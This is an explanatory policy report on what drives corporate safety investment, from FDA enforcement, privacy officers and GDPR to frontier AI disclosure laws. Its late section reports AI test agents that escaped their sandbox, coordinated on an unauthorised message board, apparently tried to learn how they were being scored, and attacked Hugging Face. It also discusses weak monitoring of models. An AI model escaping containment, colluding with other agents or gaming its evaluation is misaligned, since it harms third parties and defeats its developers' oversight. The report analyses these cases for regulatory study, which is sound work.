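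A bigger fine wouldn't change the generic company's decision. Running the old line would become more expensive, but replacing it would still cost more than closing it. A price increase of 30 cents a vial would raise the ten-year profit to $13 million and make the new line worthwhile. Hospitals might be willing to pay the extra $300,000 a year to avoid a shortage, but only if they could tell that this plant was more reliable than its cheaper rivals.

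The shortage of cisplatin, a widely used cancer drug, began in a similar way. In late 2022 FDA inspectors found serious quality problems at a plant in India owned by Intas, which supplied about half the US market. The company stopped production, and the FDA listed cisplatin as in short supply in February 2023. Doctors switched to a related drug, carboplatin, which ran short by April because its makers couldn't meet the extra demand. The FDA estimated that up to 500,000 US patients a year might need a drug of this type.

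The warning letter didn't arrive until July, so the inspection alone was enough to stop production. The FDA can't order a company to make a drug. According to Pink Sheet's *Don't Stop Manufacturing Because Of An Inspection, FDA's Cavazzoni Says*, the head of the FDA's drug centre has urged companies to speak to the agency's shortage staff before halting production during or just after an inspection.

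### The dispute over what causes shortages

Drug shortages can delay treatment, and they cost American hospitals more than $600 million a year, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Enhance Supply Chain Oversight* (2025). Critics have long blamed the FDA. A congressional committee's 2012 report accused the agency of contributing to the shortages, and in 2016 GAO linked shortages to plants that had received warning letters for failing to meet manufacturing standards.

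In 2019 the FDA attributed 62 percent of drug shortages to quality problems, a figure cited in *When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities* (2023). Blaming quality and blaming inspections are often two explanations of the same event. If an inspector finds contamination and the company shuts the plant, the shortage can be attributed to either the inspection or the contamination. The inspection's effect on supply depends on what would have happened without it. The plant might have kept supplying usable medicine for years, or it might have made people ill and then closed anyway after a recall.

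Simply comparing shortages at plants that passed and failed inspections will tend to exaggerate the harm done by enforcement, because badly run plants are more likely both to fail inspections and to break down. *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages* (Wang, Ball and colleagues, 2025) re-examined GAO's conclusion using statistical methods that try to isolate differences in inspection results that don't reflect the plant's underlying quality. Unfavourable results were associated with fewer later shortages, according to Koon's *Study* (2025), a summary from the University of Illinois.

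The paper's title suggests a possible reason, which is that a firm with the worst classification has to respond, while one with a milder result can put off repairs until something breaks. If so, strict enforcement does make many plants invest. But the finding holds only if the statistical method removes the differences in plant quality. The finding is also compatible with the cisplatin case, since enforcement could prevent many small shortages and still occasionally cause a large one by closing a dominant supplier.

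Evidence on prices supports the economic explanation. *The Role of Government Reimbursement in Drug Shortages* (2017) studied a cut in what Medicare, the US health programme for older people, paid for injectable drugs. Shortages increased more for drugs with a high share of Medicare patients. How much the cut affected a drug depended on who used it rather than on how the FDA had rated its factories, so selective inspections are less likely to explain the result.

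The risk of a shortage also weakens the FDA's threats. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the agency had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients from import bans on the factories that made them, mainly to protect supplies. An exemption may well be better for patients than no medicine. But a company that makes an essential drug and has few competitors can expect a milder penalty, so it has less reason to invest in safety before inspectors arrive.

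### Letters about marketing claims

Many warning letters object to what a company says about a drug, not to how it runs its factories, and the FDA can often gather the evidence from a website without an inspection. Deleting a misleading claim may protect patients, but it is barely an investment in safety, because a company can do it in minutes at almost no cost, while replacing a production line can take years. The company can also restore the claim later, and the FDA manual warns staff that such corrections are "easily reversible".

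Marketing letters probably account for most of the recent increase in warning letters. A senior FDA official said that the drug centre issued 50 percent more warning letters in fiscal 2025 (Eglovitch 2025, *FDA official*). Letters to telehealth companies about compounded drugs made up 22 percent of the total, and letters about manufacturing violations made up 35 percent. Of 303 letters about drugs and biological products, 143 came from reviews of websites, labels or promotions and 135 came from inspections, including 16 about clinical research (Hartmann and Oestreich 2026, *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*).

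In September 2025 the FDA announced a campaign against misleading drug advertising. It said it was sending thousands of letters telling companies to remove such advertisements, along with about 100 cease-and-desist letters. It also sent more untitled letters, which are for less serious violations. Reed Smith's *FDA inspections in 2025* counts 58 in fiscal 2025, compared with five the year before. The FDA doesn't seem to have published how many companies changed their advertisements, so it is hard to tell from the number of letters whether the campaign worked.

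The campaign also covered compounded weight-loss drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and the FDA does not approve. Pharmacies had been allowed to make copies of semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy, while the branded drugs were in short supply. The shortage ended in February 2025, but telehealth companies kept selling compounded versions, often by presenting them as customised for individual patients. In September the FDA warned dozens of companies about their claims, including Hims & Hers, which had advertised its product as having the same active ingredient as the approved drugs.

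Hims stayed in the business after the letter. In February 2026 it launched a cheap compounded semaglutide pill, then withdrew it two days later, after the FDA threatened to restrict the ingredients and the health department referred Hims to the Justice Department. Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic and Wegovy, had also threatened legal action, so we can't attribute the withdrawal to the FDA alone. Still, Hims gave up a product only when it faced possible prosecution and the loss of its supplies.

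Other companies hadn't stopped making such claims either. In March 2026 the FDA sent warning letters to another 30 telehealth companies over false or misleading claims about compounded weight-loss drugs, including claims that the drugs were the same as the approved ones.

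## What managers say moves them to spend on safety

Inspection records and breach reports rarely show why a firm spent money on safety, so some researchers have asked the managers. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two Berkeley professors, conducted the best-known interviews. They study chief privacy officers, the executives responsible for how a company handles personal data.

For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed US privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. The officers came from nine companies, according to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*. Their *Privacy in Europe* (2013) added Germany, Spain and France, bringing the total to more than sixty interviews between 2008 and 2012. Bamberger and Mulligan asked how each company defined privacy, how it organised its privacy work, and which forces inside and outside the firm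 mattered. By 2015 they had added the UK and passed 100 interviews, they told the law professor Daniel Solove.

### An open-ended standard and the officer who interprets it

Their argument starts from the lack of a general US statute governing what companies could do with personal data. The officers treated the existing narrower laws as a minimum, and one said that "the law in privacy will only get you so far". The FTC applied its ban on unfair or deceptive practices to one new practice after another, sometimes even when the company had disclosed the practice to customers. It also held public workshops where privacy advocates could argue their case, and state breach-notification laws brought lapses into the news. A lawyer's opinion that a product was legal no longer settled the matter, because the FTC might still object to the product.

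Companies therefore needed someone who could predict what regulators and customers would object to, and top managers couldn't easily do this themselves. One privacy officer's bosses asked for "a wonderful privacy program and you tell us what that means". Because top managers depended on them, privacy officers gained seniority, access to the board and wide discretion. They used this influence to place trained staff in the business units, who could raise problems while engineers were still designing a product. One company had 20 people working only on privacy and 300 more who handled it as part of their jobs.

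The interviews in Europe gave a mixed picture, which the table summarises as it stood around 2012.

| | United States | Germany | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Broad ban on unfair or deceptive practices, plus laws for some sectors | Comprehensive statute; larger firms must appoint an independent officer | Comprehensive statute with detailed formal duties | Comprehensive statute with detailed registration duties |
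| Regulator's main tools | Selected cases, workshops, guidance | Advice and consultation | Large, public fines | Registration and detailed guidance |
| Outside pressure | Advocates, press, customers | Works councils (elected employee bodies) | Consumer groups and unions, often seeking fines | Little |
| Privacy officer at leading firms | Senior, with staff across the business | Senior, with staff across the business | Lower status, mostly legal compliance | Lower status, mostly legal compliance |

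Bamberger and Mulligan suggest that the formal duties in Spain and France left the expertise with the regulator, so firms invested less in experts of their own. Several Spanish officers thought full compliance was impossible, and one said it was hard to avoid a fine even after "doing everything". In Calfee and Craswell's model, a firm in that position has little reason to spend more, because extra care barely lowers its chance of punishment. Another officer said most companies didn't declare their international data transfers because approval took so long.

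The German case makes it hard to conclude that vague law works better than detailed law. Germany's privacy statute was far more detailed than any in the United States, yet its leading firms had equally powerful privacy officers and, if anything, slightly fuller programmes. An ex ante rule had created the post and protected the officer's independence, but German officers gained much of their power only later, when breaches, penalties and bad publicity began to threaten companies' reputations. Heavy punishment wasn't enough either, since Spain had it without the same results. In both the US and Germany, firms also had to work out for themselves what the law required, and outsiders could challenge their answer.

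### Why the interviews prove less than they seem to

Bamberger and Mulligan looked for firms known for good privacy management, and they say that their results don't apply to firms in general. An average American company might have done very little in response to the same vague law. To find out, researchers would have to interview ordinary firms in each country or follow the same firms as the law changed. The countries also differed in many ways besides their privacy rules, including how often people sue.

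A senior privacy officer with 300 helpers can still lose an argument with the engineers. The interviews also did not measure breaches or misuse of data. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2017) argues that privacy officers may set policy at the top but can't embed it in a company's daily practice alone. Facebook received a favourable outside assessment before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which also gives reason to doubt that formal policy reaches daily practice.

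Privacy officers also benefit from research that finds them important. Their professional association, the IAPP, helped with the project, and the project's funders included Nokia, Intel, a consumer-privacy fund and the National Science Foundation. In IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*, Mulligan tells privacy professionals that earlier debates "missed the crucial role of the privacy professional". The account may still be right, and the researchers also spoke to regulators and engineers, but privacy officers who are asked why companies take privacy seriously are unlikely to dispute that they do.

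The FTC has also changed since then. In September 2025, its head of consumer protection rejected the idea that the agency's general statute gives it broad authority over privacy, according to AdExchanger's *FTC Consumer Protection Chief*. If companies believe the agency's authority is limited, executives will face less of the uncertainty that made them listen to privacy officers.

### Do managers notice when other firms are punished?

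The US privacy officers said they followed the FTC's cases closely. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, asked whether ordinary plant managers follow environmental penalties as closely. They chose eight serious cases that the EPA had announced in the second half of 2000. In one, a vice president of a Denver electroplating company received a 12-month sentence for letting metals run into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings. The researchers telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and states. Four in five of the facilities they contacted took part, and most had fewer than 100 employees.

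| Answer | Share of facilities |
|---|---|
| Remembered at least one fine on another company | 89% |
| Could describe a particular case | 71% |
| Recognised the EPA's case in their own industry | 42% |
| Had ever acted after hearing of a penalty elsewhere | 63% |
| Had reviewed their environmental programme | 57% |
| Had put in new equipment | 32% |

Managers' knowledge of penalties was vague. The median manager could think of eight company fines in the country over the previous year or two, although Louisiana alone fined 31 companies in a single year. Of those willing to guess the fine in the case from their industry, 68 percent guessed about a tenth of the actual amount.

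Thornton and colleagues found only a weak link between managers' knowledge of fines and the risk they perceived, and no link between the perceived risk of a fine and action. Both links should be clear if firms respond to the expected penalty, because news of a fine would raise a manager's estimate of the risk and prompt action. Yet managers who could describe particular cases were clearly more likely to have acted. Each case they could describe, up to two, multiplied the odds that they had acted by about 2.7.

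The researchers think this is because most of these firms already intended to comply. News of a penalty reminds managers to check their plant's routines, and the check sometimes turns up a fault that needs fixing. It also reassures firms paying for compliance that competitors who cheat get caught. When managers heard the actual punishment in their industry's case, 85 percent called it reasonable, and most of those who objected thought it too lenient.

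The reminder explanation fits the fact that reviewing the programme was the most common response. But the survey asked whether managers had *ever* acted, and measured only how they saw the risk at the time of the survey. They may have thought it was higher when they acted. The survey also asked about the risk to an imaginary offender, which law-abiding managers may not think applies to their own plants. The researchers estimated that only 10 to 20 percent of firms responded to the EPA case. By then, the United States had been seriously enforcing environmental law for more than 25 years. In a new programme, firms don't yet know whether the regulator will seriously enforce the rules, so early penalties may do more to change their minds.

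The same team held longer interviews at 35 chemical and electroplating plants in Washington and Ohio. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2005) reports that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than any particular penalty, whether on the manager's own firm or on another. Small and medium-sized firms worried about enforcement much more than large ones did. Many of the chemical companies cared so much about their reputation that they did more than the law required. But social pressures like this aren't enough in every industry, as *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) found in trucking.

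Managers weigh penalties as economists expect when they are told how large and how likely a fine is. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* presented environmental managers with hypothetical fines of different sizes and likelihoods. The managers responded equally to a larger fine and a likelier one, as the expected-penalty formula predicts. The telephone survey suggests, though, that managers have only a rough idea of either figure in their ordinary work.

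### Security budgets: controls and paperwork

Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, interviewed 40 executives, mostly heads of security at large organisations in finance, retail, health care and government. HealthExec reports that IBM's security business sponsored the study and that more than 80 percent of the executives said support from senior management and the board was broad and growing. Moore told My TechDecisions that some managements wanted to fund security faster than their security chiefs could hire staff.

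Skilled staff were still scarce ten years later, when *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, the UK and the United States. The managers increasingly saw security as a competitive advantage, but their firms also lacked resources and met resistance from their own culture. A tougher penalty can raise a security budget within months, but it doesn't provide the trained engineers a firm needs.

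Boards often can't judge the security they are paying for. Security experts interviewed for *Inexpert Supervision* said that directors without relevant knowledge tended to ask superficial questions, or to ask "Could that happen to us?" after an incident in the news. The questions prompted by news closely resemble the reminder effect among plant managers. Some boards also relied on the head of security to teach them how to oversee security, including how to evaluate that person's own requests for money.

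Nearly all 40 organisations in the 2015 study used a framework, a structured way to assess their security and set priorities. A security chief can make a clear case for more money to close the gaps the framework reveals, but ENR's *Survey Tells How Firms Manage Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that firms generally paid more attention to process than to outcomes.

The difference between protection and process matters even more under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and combines detailed duties with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Suppose the GDPR leads a company to spend an extra €1 million, with €400,000 going to encryption and access controls and €600,000 to records and supplier contracts. A survey of budgets would show a €1 million increase, but only €400,000 of it would directly make data harder to steal. Some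 of the records are useful, because a company can't protect data it doesn't know it has, but adding one more supplier contract to a hundred nearly identical ones probably doesn't protect anyone.

noyb's *Evidence Based GDPR Optimisation* (2026) asked data protection officers which duties took most of their time and which did most to protect people. noyb is a Vienna-based campaign group that brings complaints against companies. It observes that dealings between companies and the suppliers that process data for them often create the most paperwork. PPC Land's *GDPR pros want less paperwork, not fewer rights* gives the sample as 510 officers, whom noyb recruited in July 2025 through social media and a newsletter. Readers of a campaign group's newsletter may well be keener on privacy than other officers. The survey also asked about time and not money, so it can't show how companies divide their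 budgets.

In an earlier noyb survey, reported in Decision Marketing's *Revealed*, 67.4 percent of respondents said that a fine on their own company would move its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5 percent said that fines on other organisations would influence their company. The second figure is close to the 63 percent of American plants that had acted on news of a penalty, though the noyb figure is based on predictions and the plant figure on recollections. The survey may overstate the effect of fines, because noyb campaigns for more of them and a fine elsewhere gives an officer a good argument for a bigger budget.

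noyb's *DPO survey* also found that 74 percent of data protection officers said the authorities would find significant violations at an average company. About a year after the GDPR took effect, 57 percent of European businesses surveyed by the accounting firm RSM were confident that they followed the rules, according to Silicon UK. The answers don't strictly conflict, because the officers were judging an average company and the businesses were judging themselves, but they suggest that a company's confidence is a poor guide to whether it complies.

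### Where the answers and the measurements disagree

Most plant managers did not recognise a major case in their own industry, but Johnson found that OSHA's press releases had a large effect on other workplaces. Limited news coverage may be part of the explanation, as only ten of the 40 EPA press releases that Thornton and colleagues checked had led to more than 15 news stories. Johnson also studied workplaces near the one that OSHA had penalised, where people were more likely to hear about the penalty. Publicity can also work through employees, and a manager who repairs a machine because workers complained may never connect the repair with a press release.

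The emphasis on sustained enforcement is harder to check because the OSHA experiments measured only the effect of an additional inspection. The interviews are better evidence on this point, though they can't measure the size of the effect.

Managers are probably least reliable when explaining how money affects their decisions. They talk about duty and reputation, and few would tell an interviewer that they stopped upgrading a plant because its parent company no longer had to pay for the clean-up. Akey and Appel found roughly that pattern after the *Bestfoods* decision. But the resulting rise in pollution was modest, so most of the plants' efforts to limit it evidently had other causes, which may well include duty, reputation and the rules that still applied.

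Privacy officers credit breach-notification laws with getting their boards to listen to them about data security and approve spending. But Murciano-Goroff found that the laws led firms to run only slightly newer server software. Both findings can be true if much of the money went to lawyers, staff and customer notices.

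## Frontier AI developers under disclosure laws in the United States and the EU

Companies under the GDPR spend much of their privacy effort on documents, and documents are even more central to the new laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires these companies to publish a safety framework stating how they will test for severe risks and respond to any they find. The EU asks for a similar document through a code of practice.

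These laws are ex ante rules, but the companies themselves decide most of what the frameworks contain.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

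A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The act requires the company to follow its framework but doesn't set a danger threshold or require any particular safeguard. If the company doesn't follow the framework, California can seek a penalty, much as the FTC holds companies to their own promises in deception cases.

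The frameworks address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

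Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must report "critical safety incidents". They may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or follow their framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

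New York and Illinois adopted the same basic design, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a common regulatory template. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed Illinois General Assembly *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill that became law.

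| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for enforcement |
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Presumed to be covered above 10²⁵ operations |
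| Revenue threshold for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Submit to the EU's AI Office, if the company signed the code |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Yearly compliance audit by an outsider | No | No | Yes | No |
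| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a company must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. The main addition is an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and charges the developers for its operating costs. A large developer that doesn't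 register with the office can be fined $1,000 a day.

Illinois followed in July and became the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the engrossed text, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

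The EU's AI Act requires more than disclosure. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, keep the models adequately secure and report serious incidents. The word "adequately" makes this partly a reasonableness standard. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that summer, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk and must justify them to the AI Office.

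The EU also has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

### The size of the penalties

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the act sets no penalty for those that don't. Amendments in September 2025 lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

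Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, it takes in California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, in about eight minutes and New York's $3 million maximum in about 23 minutes. Its annual revenue at that rate would be $68 billion, so the EU's maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

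A company could owe more than $1 million in California if it committed several violations, but the act doesn't specify how to count them. If a developer skips a promised test and then uses the model for 100 days, a court might find one violation or 100. FTC orders are clearer, since each day of a violation can count separately.

A company that was certain to be caught would spend at most $1 million to avoid a single $1 million fine, so the fine alone is unlikely to motivate expensive precautions. OpenAI has said that tighter security for training and testing its models caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

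The penalty could even encourage companies to promise less. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to spend $5 million on outside testing before each release. If it skips the tests for one model, it saves $5 million and risks a $1 million fine. If it deletes the commitment first, it saves the same amount and owes no fine, provided it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Customers, employees or journalists might object to the deletion if they noticed it.

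### New frameworks and confidential reports

Twelve developers published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit on AI safety in Seoul, before any of the three states had passed its law. Several of these companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, issued new versions in 2026.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is a clearer response to the law. Anthropic wrote it in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and had published four versions by July 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that one passage follows the act's wording almost exactly. In the same passage, Anthropic also promises a changelog, which the act doesn't require. But Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

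The reports companies send to California are harder to study. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish anonymised totals until January 2027. Confidentiality should encourage reporting, since potential plaintiffs don't see the reports. It also means outsiders can't yet tell whether companies have reported anything.

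These documents can show what a company has promised to do and whether its promises are getting stronger or weaker, but not how much it spends on safety.

### How frameworks change

Zhu, a researcher at the University of Oxford, collected every retrievable public version of the twelve developers' frameworks. Seven companies had published more than one version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments across them, recording whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, moved, removed or added each one. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would happen as a result.

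Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's account of a revision would learn about each change. Companies had published accounts of eight of the revisions. The other four were all by xAI, which published none.

The eight revisions contained 392 material changes. Of these, 64 percent failed a strict test, which required the company's account to make clear that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Thirty percent failed a lenient test, which required only that the account mention that type of commitment. About a third of all changes passed the lenient test but failed the strict one, often because the company had described a general theme without saying what had happened to individual commitments.

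Google DeepMind had defined its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version drops the number and replaces the dates with "historical rates", although the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access. The second framework made outside evaluation discretionary, and its 12-item changelog did not include this change.

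Across all 12 revisions, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Their accounts of the revisions failed the strict test for 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. The comparison includes only 54 strengthenings, but the pattern held in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account.

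The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If these are included, just under half of all material changes were weakenings. The study also doesn't weigh commitments by importance, though a company could make its framework safer overall by dropping several minor ones and adding an important one.

The coding is a further weakness. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did the first pass and the repeat checks. Zhu, who had also formed the hypothesis and written the coding rules, alone decided the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but less well on which ones the companies had announced. On a sample of 50 commitments, their coding gave strict rates of 52 and 55 percent, against Zhu's 58 percent. The overall result therefore seems fairly robust, even if many individual codes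 are debatable. The study also covers Anthropic's own frameworks, which is another reason for people to check a sample.

A simple before-and-after comparison gives little sign that SB 53 made companies more open. Companies' accounts of their changes failed the strict test in 60 percent of cases before 2026 and 67 percent afterwards. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell slightly, from 78 to 72 percent. By Zhu's counts, new commitments rose from 26 to 43 percent of all material changes, as one would expect if the law made companies cover more subjects. But almost half of the later additions came from a single revision by Meta.

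These figures can't establish what the laws caused. The strict test compares only three revisions before 2026 with five afterwards, mostly by different companies. The EU's code arrived at around the same time, and the models themselves were changing quickly. There is also no comparison group of similar developers that the laws don't cover. Companies might have weakened their frameworks more without SB 53, or they might have weakened them because breaking a promise had become illegal.

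Zhu's proposed remedy doesn't depend on settling this question. SB 53 requires companies to justify a revised framework, and the EU code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, but a few general sentences can satisfy both. Zhu would require a list of every material change and its direction. A redline, which marks each edit, would also suffice. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions but not for the largest, in which 58 of 86 material changes failed the strict test.

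### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models when they escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

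An AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked another company, which is close to what SB 53's drafters feared. Yet the state said the attack did not meet the act's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Comparing the attack with the act's four kinds of reportable incident helps explain why.

| Reportable incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
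|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), causing death or injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No known harm on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Control was lost, but there was no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

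The last category leaves the most room for disagreement. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, and the agents used a communication channel that OpenAI hadn't approved. But escaping controls doesn't necessarily mean deceiving the developer, and the state would also have to conclude that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

California's lawmakers narrowed the definition of a reportable incident in September 2025, when they amended the bill to limit some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. An earlier draft might have covered the attack. New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their 72-hour reporting deadlines would not have applied to it.

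OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This shows that companies sometimes reveal serious failures when the law doesn't require it. It is weaker evidence that they would reveal a failure nobody else could detect, since Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI on its own. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, which may affect whether other companies disclose.

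In August OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also proposed stronger security requirements throughout development. The monitoring proposal would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but apparently not agents that break into their own developer's computers.

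The request may partly reflect self-interest. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. But OpenAI also paused part of its internal work on a model called Astra after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own.

The EU's code defines reportable incidents more broadly. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. It is unclear whether this applies to the Hugging Face attack, because the AI Act exempts some research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks.

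### What a published risk report can establish

Even a detailed report may leave readers with the wrong impression. In October 2026 METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals that their developer didn't intend.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. But its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) attributes this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

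A company with weak safeguards can truthfully report a low risk if its models aren't yet capable of causing a catastrophe. If its next model is more capable, the same safeguards could be inadequate. A reader who looked only at the report's conclusion would therefore learn little about whether the company was spending enough on safety.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Such omissions may be reasonable, since details about monitoring could help someone evade it. SB 53 lets companies remove information from the documents it requires, for example to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe and justify what they removed.

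An outside reviewer with access to confidential material can correct that impression, which supports giving Illinois's auditors unredacted documents. To match METR's review, the auditors would need to go further than the law requires, because METR examined whether the evidence justified Anthropic's conclusion, not just whether the company had followed its own procedures. This was one review of one company, and developers that don't invite outsiders to examine their evidence could have stronger or weaker safeguards than Anthropic.

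### The case for collecting evidence first

Supporters of the state laws reply that it's too early to prescribe particular safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too soon may lock in ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose their practices and letting the government check them, so that later laws can be based on better evidence.

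*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, also defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The FTC's reversal on regular password changes supports this argument. AI safety methods are much newer than passwords, and a safeguard that seems essential today could prove as useless as those password changes.

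The Carnegie report's contributors know the subject well, but some have since taken jobs with organisations that have a stake in the law. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic and another at California's Office of Emergency Services, while a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI. The report still offers some criticism of SB 53, saying that California will need to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

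The evidence-first argument is a good reason to let companies choose their own safeguards for now, but it gives little support for a high reporting threshold. If the purpose is to learn about risks before they cause a disaster, escapes that hurt nobody are among the most useful incidents to report, and reporting one confidentially would put little burden on a company. Zhu's findings raise a similar problem, since lawmakers can't easily learn from the frameworks if companies don't say what they have changed.

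SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It doesn't require the department to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

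## Lawsuits and investigations against AI developers, and what the firms changed

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, although the state's AI safety law did not require the company to report it. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The suit is the first big test of ex post enforcement against a frontier developer for a failure during testing.

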